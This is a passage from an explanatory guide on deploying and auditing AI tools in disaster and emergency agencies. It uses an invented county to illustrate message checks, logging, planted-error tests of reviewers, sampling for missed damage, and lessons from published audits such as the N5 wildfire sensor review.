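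- the approved information has no answer, or staff haven't checked it in the past 12 hours
- the person asks for a human, or asks the same thing twice.

If nobody is available to take over a conversation at 3 a.m., the chatbot should give the emergency number, say when a caseworker will next be available, and put the conversation at the top of the morning's list. It must not leave the person expecting a reply overnight.

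### Non-emergency calls

Some emergency call centres use AI to answer their non-emergency lines. Grist reports that a public employees' union in Syracuse, New York, has sued the local government over such a service. The article presents the lawsuit as a sign of public distrust in AI, but it is weak evidence of what callers think, because a union may have other reasons to sue, such as protecting its members' jobs.

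The main danger is that some calls to a non-emergency line are emergencies. A caller who reports water in the basement, for example, may not mention that the fuse box is down there. If a line gets 400 calls a day, 1% of them emergencies, software that detects 90% of the emergencies would miss one every two or three days. In a flood, the line might get 1,200 calls a day, 5% of them emergencies, and the same software would miss six a day.

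There is still a reasonable case for using the software. A caller who waits 40 minutes on hold is also at risk, and every question about sandbags that the software answers frees a dispatcher to take a 911 call. The agency should compare the two arrangements on recorded calls and set the software to transfer a call at any hint of danger, even if most transfers are unnecessary. Callers should also be able to reach a person at any point by asking.

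Buyers of language-model tools may not know what to ask about them. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of one such tool in use at an American 911 centre, argues that common misconceptions about language technology and gaps in accountability can together lead to risky deployments. It also notes that commercial developers seldom use model cards, short documents that describe how a model was built and tested. A county can ask for one before signing a contract.

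### Staff who use their own accounts

Most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, according to Grist, but the experts it interviewed are certain that many staff use it anyway. Officials in Sutton's training sessions often show her good alerts that they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a May 2026 guide from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, reports that 75% of humanitarian practitioners use AI regularly for work, while fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal policy on it.

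A ban on staff using chatbots may be right for an agency where nobody could check the output, but it is very hard to enforce on personal phones. Staff who break the ban have a reason to hide it, so the person approving a message won't know to look for invented details. The agency also has no record of what staff typed into the chatbot, and this may include callers' addresses.

Approving a tool gives the agency a log, a contract that covers its data and one product to train people on. It also takes money and time, and will probably lead to more AI-written text, some of it from people who would have obeyed a ban. Greenberg and Anderson recommend issuing a policy, even an interim one, and training users. Nobody seems to have compared how many mistakes occur when agencies approve a tool with how many occur when they ban AI.

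Approval looks like the better choice for most agencies, if the checks apply to every public message, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The source check would have caught the sting jet error even if the official had never admitted to using a chatbot. A training session could give staff ten drafts, four with a planted error such as a closed shelter or the wrong river, and then show them the answers. A county with one employee can't run this alone, but a state could run it for all its counties in an afternoon.

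### Clearer messages, and more of them

In some disasters, people wrote warnings poor enough that a language model could easily match them. During the 2019 wildfires, Australian officials used the phrase "Watch and Act", which the government later admitted had confused people. A model that learned from old alerts might repeat such phrases, but a human or machine editor told to use plain words would remove them. Faster warnings also help, because someone warned ten minutes earlier can walk about 800 metres further.

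The same speed makes it easy to send too many warnings, and residents can tire of them much as reviewers tire of alarms. Sutton calls this warning fatigue and saw it in Montecito, California, where heavy rain caused a mudslide a few weeks after the Thomas Fire of 2017. Some residents didn't want to evacuate for the second time in a month. The county had also told people in the "voluntary" evacuation zone to be prepared to leave, when most of them should have left at once. The mudslide killed 23 people. We can't tell how many of them better wording would have saved and how many were tired of warnings.

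AI could improve the wording of alerts but also worsen alert fatigue. In a hypothetical example, if a clear message persuades 60% of households to leave, an unclear one persuades 45%, and each needless alert lowers the response by five percentage points, then three extra needless alerts cancel the gain from clearer wording. The real effect of needless alerts may be smaller. Most Google users who got an earthquake alert but felt nothing still found it helpful, though nobody had asked them to leave home. A sensible limit is to send a new alert only when the place, the action or the deadline has changed, and to put everything else on a web page.

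The effect on trust is harder to predict. Ginny Katz, who founded a consultancy that advises disaster officials on technology, told Grist that AI-generated content "does not feel authentic". Other experts think it is too early to tell. In the translation study, the Chinese speakers initially expected ChatGPT to revise better than they did, and the Spanish speakers expected it to do worse. Ayvazyan and colleagues note that some minority communities would rather rely on a machine than on an interpreter they don't know.

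Too much trust is also a risk. Forty-four percent of the Chinese speakers preferred ChatGPT's revised doorway instruction to their own, although ChatGPT's was still ambiguous. The researchers suspect that its natural style hid the problem. People can no longer treat fluent writing as a rough sign that somebody took care over a message.

People also want someone to be responsible for a warning. The Spanish students brought up the 2024 Valencia floods, when warnings came late, and one of them said that if ChatGPT alone had written the messages, nobody would really be at fault. An agency can make sure that an official takes responsibility for each message and that mistakes get corrected quickly.

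### Before a message goes out

The procedure below is for Marsh County. The last column gives a mistake that each step could have caught or limited.

| Step | What staff do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approved facts only | The duty officer enters the hazard, place, action, time and shelter in a form. The model may reword them but not add to them. | The advice about higher ground in the New Mexico revision |
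| Source check | A second person finds each fact in a current bulletin, gauge reading or field report and notes its time. | The sting jet |
| Language check | Someone who speaks the language reads the translation and explains in English what they would do. | The Spanish doorway |
| Named approver | An official with the authority to order the action reads the final text on a phone and releases it. | A blank where the location should be |
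| Correction plan | The approver has a correction template ready and a list of every channel that carried the message. | A wrong graphic that people keep sharing |

Each review step needs a suitable reviewer. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy recommends choosing reviewers with both the knowledge and the authority to act on what they find. A press officer can judge whether a message is clear but usually can't judge a wind forecast. For the source check, a county with one employee could arrange in advance to read the message's facts over the phone to the local forecast office or the next county's duty officer.

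With a form and templates, the checks on an English warning might take five minutes. If a levee has broken and even that is too long, the approver can send a template that the county checked before the season, with only the street names filled in. Checking translations is the step most likely to cause delay, so the county should send the English version as soon as it is ready and use pre-translated templates for other languages. If it has no template and can't reach a speaker of the language, an unchecked translation of one short sentence, such as "Leave Ferry Lane now", is probably better than silence, but a whole page of unchecked instructions is much riskier.

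Staff should send a correction through every channel that carried the mistake, without waiting to find out how it happened. The correction should identify the false statement, give the right one and include the time: "Correction, 4:20 p.m.: The 4:05 alert listed the wrong shelter. Lincoln School is closed. Go to Marsh High School." Staff should also take down the original, or mark it "wrong" if people are already sharing it. In this case, they should also send someone to Lincoln School to redirect families who left home before the correction arrived.

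## Auditing whether the boundary held

After a flood, Marsh County needs to find out whether its ranking model ran only within the limits and whether dispatchers really controlled it. Memory is unreliable, because a supervisor at the end of a 12-hour shift may wrongly believe that they checked everything. The county therefore needs records, and it has to decide before the flood what to record.

### What to log

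The table shows a log entry for one invented rescue request.

| Item | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text message at 02:14, "Water at the window, two kids", Ferry Lane, gauge at 8.7 m | Whether the message and the river were within the limits |
| Model version | 3.2 | Whether the county had tested this version |
| Output | Rank 31 of 44 | Whether the ranking made sense |
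| Confidence | 0.62 | Whether the three-minute deadline applied |
| Who saw it | Dispatcher 14, at 02:16 | Whether an authorised person read it in time |
| Time spent | 40 seconds | Whether they had time to think about it |
| Decision | Sent boat 3 at 02:17 | What the dispatcher did |
| Override | Yes, moved to the top, reason "children in danger" | How often staff disagree with the model, and why |
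| Result | Crew reached four people at 02:41 | Whether the dispatcher or the model was right |

The dispatcher met the deadline here, but the model had ranked a life-threatening request in the bottom half of its list. The county's stop rule requires the supervisor to switch the model off if this happens twice within an hour. If the second such request came at 03:05 and the model ran until 03:50, the supervisor took 45 minutes to act, and the auditor should find out why.

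The result is the hardest item to get, because it comes from a crew, a hospital or a building inspector, sometimes weeks later. Putting the same reference number on the request, the crew's report and the hospital record makes the result easier to trace.

The log should also cover what staff and software left out, such as inputs the model rejected and requests nobody opened. In a case that didn't involve AI, some FEMA crews passed over homes with Trump campaign signs after Hurricane Milton in 2024. According to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, no policy required crews to explain why they skipped homes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If inspectors visited only the houses that software had marked as damaged, there could likewise be no record of why they skipped the others. Staff could choose a reason from a short fixed list, which would make the answers easier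 to count than free text and give staff less room to enter details they shouldn't collect.

Suppliers may not keep the records an auditor needs. The Department of Homeland Security paid N5 Sensors, a Maryland company, to develop AI wildfire sensors. Kassis reports in *U.S. Federal Audit Finds AI Wildfire Sensors Failed to Reliably Detect Fires* that the company had no policy on how long to keep data, which limited what federal auditors could analyse. A county should keep its own copy of the log for longer than the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act.

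AI agents need a log of every step, including every search they ran, program they used and order they drafted. Jensen and colleagues warn that using agents often makes it harder to see how an output was produced, and that many emergency management offices may lack the technical skill to check the steps in between.

An agency's logs don't cover tools it doesn't know about. The City of Fort Worth, Texas's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) concluded that AI use can be difficult to track because it is sometimes hard to tell AI's work from an employee's. After a disaster, a county can ask staff which other tools they used, and it will get more honest answers if it promises not to punish them.

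### Measures and how they mislead

An auditor can calculate most of the usual measures from the log in an afternoon, but each can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | What it is | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use outside the boundary | Share of outputs that broke a written limit | Zero may mean that the gauge had failed and nobody recorded the level, or that staff had moved to a personal chatbot |
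| Override rate | Share of recommendations that staff rejected | A low rate may come from a good model or from staff who approve everything |
| Review time | How long staff had each item open | A dispatcher may leave a request on the screen while on the phone, and a median can hide an hour of four-second approvals |
| Backlog | Number of unread items, and the age of the oldest | An average over the shift hides the peak, and staff can clear a queue by closing items unread |
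| Errors by area and group | Share of cases the software got wrong in each place or for each group | A place where nobody checked the results has no recorded errors |

A high figure can also be misleading. If supervisors properly approved 30 exceptions to the gauge limit and the model ranked those requests well, the limit may be too tight.

Errors by group are hard to measure when the county has withheld names and nationality from the model. The auditor can still compare requests in Spanish with those in English, or requests from different streets. They should read the cases as well as count them, since a group with 12 requests is too small for a reliable percentage.

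### What a 1% override rate means

Suppose reviewers check 2,000 damage labels after a storm and change 20 (1%), and inspectors later confirm that all 20 changes were correct. The software may have made very few other mistakes, or the reviewers may have missed most of its mistakes.

The county can find out by planting errors it knows about. Someone outside the review team takes 50 pictures of buildings that inspectors have confirmed as damaged, labels them "undamaged" and mixes them in with the others. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, then

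real errors ≈ correct overrides ÷ share of planted errors caught.

| Invented example, 2,000 labels | Attentive reviewers | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels correctly changed | 20 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Estimated real errors | 25 | 200 |
| Real errors still on the map | 5 | 180 |

The estimate is rough. With only 5 of 50 caught, the true catch rate could be from about 3% to 22%, so there could be between 90 and 600 real errors. Even 90 would be a serious problem, and the override rate alone did not reveal it.

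Airport security uses a similar test. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes undercover audits in which investigators try to get simulated weapons or explosives past the screeners. Marsh County can't run this kind of test in its live queue of rescue requests, so it tests dispatchers on saved calls.

Damage labels are safer to plant because there is time to remove them. One person should keep the list of planted pictures, delete them before the map goes out, and stop planting when the backlog grows. The pictures also have to look local. If they all show palm trees and the county has none, reviewers will spot every one and the measured catch rate will be far too high.

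Staff should know that the county plants errors, but not when. They will probably resent the tests if managers use the results to discipline individuals, and a low catch rate at 5 a.m. may reflect the shift pattern more than the person on duty.

### Checking what the software did not flag

Agencies naturally check the cases that software flags, because those are the ones they act on. They can then measure the software's precision, but not what it missed. One emergency agency that tried the N5 sensors received 13 alerts between May 2024 and April 2025, and nine were false. From those alerts alone, it is possible to calculate that about 31% were right, but not how many fires the sensors missed.

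Federal auditors had to use other sources to find fires that the sensors missed. In July 2023, a camera detected a fire about 3.5 miles from a sensor that had sent no alert. In March 2025, four sensors in Tennessee missed a brush fire near homes, although one sensor was only half a mile from the fire.

Buildings are easier to audit than fires because an inspector can still visit them weeks later. Suppose the software marked 20,000 buildings as undamaged. The county picks 300 of them at random, and inspectors find that 6 are damaged. That is 2%, which suggests the software missed about 400 damaged buildings in all.

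Because the sample is small, the true rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.7%, only about one sample in 40 would contain six or more damaged buildings, and six or fewer would be equally unlikely if the rate were 4.3%. Across 20,000 buildings, the interval corresponds to about 150 to 860 missed buildings. Inspecting four times as many buildings (1,200) and finding 24 damaged would narrow this to about 260 to 590.

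The county can also use this estimate to work out the share of damaged buildings that the software found. If inspectors confirmed damage at 1,600 of the buildings it flagged, the software found 1,600 of about 2,000 damaged buildings, or about 80%. Given the interval around the estimate, the share could be anywhere from 65% to 91%.

The overall rate does not show where the misses are. Suppose 30 of the 300 buildings were in caravan parks, and those 30 included 5 of the 6 damaged buildings.

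| Invented example | Marked undamaged | Inspected | Found damaged | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caravan parks | 2,000 | 30 | 5 (17%) | 333 |
| Everywhere else | 18,000 | 270 | 1 (0.4%) | 67 |
| Total | 20,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 400 |

Five out of 30 is too little evidence for a precise rate, but enough to justify inspecting the rest of the caravan parks. An auditor who suspects a weak spot beforehand can inspect more buildings there, then weight the results by the number of buildings in each area. Utkar recommends planning how to check outputs against field information before deployment, and asking which populations the data may underrepresent. Those populations are good candidates for the extra sampling.

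Scattered houses provide more information than whole streets because neighbouring houses tend to flood together, although inspectors will want to do whole streets to save time. The inspection list should also include some buildings the software flagged as damaged, because inspectors may look less carefully if they know it rated every house on the list undamaged.

Emergency call centres already review a sample of their calls, and they could adapt this routine to audit AI. According to Buono (2026), in *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls*, national standards call for reviewing at least 2% of 911 calls each year, which is 12,000 of the roughly 600,000 that Long Beach, California, receives. Supervisors used to review these calls by hand, and the city is now bringing in AI to do it. If AI also sorts the calls, a person should still listen to some of them, since both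 programs may misunderstand the same accents.

A random 2% sample is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If call-sorting software wrongly ranked 30 life-threatening calls in a year, the sample would more likely than not contain none of them. A better way is to start from outcomes and check how the software ranked the call for every patient who reached hospital in a critical condition.

### Who does the audit

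Emergency agencies normally hold an after-action review, in which the people involved go through what happened and what to change. Only they can explain why a supervisor ignored the stop rule at 03:05. They also have reasons to judge themselves leniently, especially the official who bought the software. In Marsh County, L. Kowalski owns the ranking model, so someone else should run its review. The first step is to save the logs, including the supplier's, before they are routinely deleted.

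An outside auditor has less at stake and should choose the sample, because an agency could pick the night it performed best. Federal agencies have inspectors general for this kind of work. In April 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general's office reported on the National Weather Service's actions during the catastrophic Texas flash flood. A small county could ask the state auditor or a university to do the audit, or swap reviewers with a neighbouring county.

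Outside auditors still depend on access. In Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (2026), the inspector general said a department policy had hampered his office's investigation of the skipped homes. A county should therefore write the auditor's right of access to the logs, staff and supplier into both the contract and the boundary, so that an official can't quietly withdraw it after a response goes wrong.

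When software marks a flooded house as undamaged, the residents know about the mistake before any auditor does. They can report it only if they know that software was involved and whom to tell. McElhinney warns that trust erodes quickly when AI systems move faster than people can question them. A useful letter to residents might read: "Software marked your home as undamaged from a picture taken on 4 October. If this is wrong, call this number and an inspector will visit within five days."

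The result of each appeal should go into the log, so that one family's appeal can reveal a mistake that affected the whole street. The county can use complaints to find patterns, but it also needs the random sample to estimate error rates. If 40 households complain and inspectors find that 25 are right, the software may still have missed more than 25 houses, because many people will have lost their phones, moved in with relatives or given up. An area may have no complaints because nobody there got the letter.

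### Published audits

Few auditors have published findings on AI in emergency or disaster agencies. The inspector general's April 2026 report on the N5 sensors has the most evidence about field performance. The Department of Homeland Security tested 110 sensors in 2022 and 2023 and then about 300 more in four US states and Canada, at a cost of nearly three million dollars.

The auditors found that the sensors failed to detect fires consistently or send timely alerts. Four of the 13 listed alerts were correct, and three of those came after someone had called 911. One sensor 500 feet from a burning building sent its alert 45 minutes after responders had set off. The sensors analyse particles in the air, so they depend on the wind. At a controlled burn in Tennessee, four sensors were 20 to 25 feet from the fire, but only the two downwind detected it.

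Thirteen alerts from one agency are too few to reliably estimate the precision of the whole programme. The missed fires at several sites are stronger evidence and share a physical explanation. Kassis notes that an official had described the sensors as part of a larger detection system, but the department used them on their own throughout the tests. This was as much a boundary failure as a technical one, because nobody enforced the condition under which the sensors were supposed to work.

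Fort Worth's audit is closer to what most cities could afford. The auditors surveyed 27 departments, 18 of which used AI, interviewed staff and watched some of them use it. Emergency staff used AI to transcribe, translate and summarise 911 calls and to separate emergencies from other calls. The fire department stopped using AI translation for dispatch in 2025. The auditors found no breaches of city policy and concluded that staff check AI output for accuracy.

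That conclusion rests on interviews, documents and demonstrations, and people check more carefully when an auditor is watching. The auditors did not measure how many errors staff caught. They found no case in which staff used AI with confidential or personal health information, but noted that the emergency and police departments handle such information and use an AI platform made for 911 centres. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless the sample did not include 911 calls.

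The audit was still useful for checking the paperwork. The city had replaced its 2023 AI policy in December 2025, but staff could still find the old one in February 2026, so a dispatcher could have followed out-of-date rules.

Other federal reviews deal mostly with governance. In February 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity. The department listed two such uses, and one turned out not to be AI. GAO recommended that the department check the accuracy of its inventory and the reliability of its data, and the department agreed. An auditor can't pick a fair sample of systems from a list that nobody has checked. The department's list is also growing, from 41 AI uses in 2023 to 183 in 2024 by GAO's count.

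Inspectors general have found similar gaps elsewhere. FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* reports that the veterans' health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that the Agriculture Department lacked required controls for monitoring AI. Neither review concerned disaster response. Some publications on disaster response, such as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence in Natural Hazard Modeling* (2023) and *Wildfire Management* (2025), describe what the technology can do but do not audit an agency's system.

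### Changing the boundary

An audit should lead to a decision about each limit. The table gives four invented findings for Marsh County.

| Finding | Change | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Most missed buildings are in caravan parks | Narrow: the map shows caravan parks as "unknown" and inspectors visit them | Nothing, the change applies at once |
| The model ranked requests well during approved exceptions up to 9.4 m | Widen: raise the gauge limit from 9.0 to 9.4 m | Tests on other floods above 9.0 m, then silent running |
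| The model keeps ranking "water in the street" too low | Retrain: the supplier adds corrected examples | The new version passes all the old tests, because fixing one phrase may make others worse |
| Reviewers catch 10% of planted errors and the map contains many real ones | Withdraw: staff return to the fallback | The software and the review both pass new tests |

Narrowing a limit needs less evidence than widening it, for the same reason that a supervisor may tighten a limit during a flood without anyone else's approval. One good night above 9.0 m is weak evidence for a higher limit, especially if supervisors approved exceptions only when the requests looked easy.

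Overrides help with these decisions if someone reviews them together. *Beyond the algorithm* (Mahanta and Johnson) describes GANNET, a system from the organisation Data Friendly Space that uses language models to summarise crisis reports. In the Palestinian territories it kept merging information on Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. Analysts could correct each summary by hand, but they also documented the pattern, and the organisation reconfigured the system to report on each governorate separately.

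After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the same system took in government propaganda as ordinary crisis news. An outside body, the Myanmar Information Management Unit, flagged it, and staff then removed it. Mahanta and Johnson give the developer's account without numbers, so it is unclear how many such errors got through. Still, the case is a good reason to let outsiders see the output, because the organisation's staff began overriding the system only after someone else had noticed the problem.

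Retraining needs a deadline. By the end of the wildfire tests, the N5 sensors had collected more than two million hours of data. Officials expected the AI to improve with more data, but neither they nor the company could work out how much more it would need. A county in that position should set a date by which the retrained version must pass the tests, and withdraw the software if that version fails.

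Each finding also needs a named person and a date for checking that the change has been made. CBS News reports that a former homeland security secretary told lawmakers her department had carried out all the recommendations from the airport tests, but that a later inspector general's memo cast doubt on this. In Marsh County, someone other than the person responsible for making a change should confirm it by rerunning the test that failed.

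Agencies should publish what they find, because the next buyer may not know about the problem. The Department of Homeland Security ended its contract with N5 in December 2024, but the audit came out 16 months later, partly because of government shutdowns. Santa Clara County in California has approved 30 N5 sensors for up to $260,000. The sensors may work better there alongside cameras, and the county could check by listing every fire that someone else reported first.
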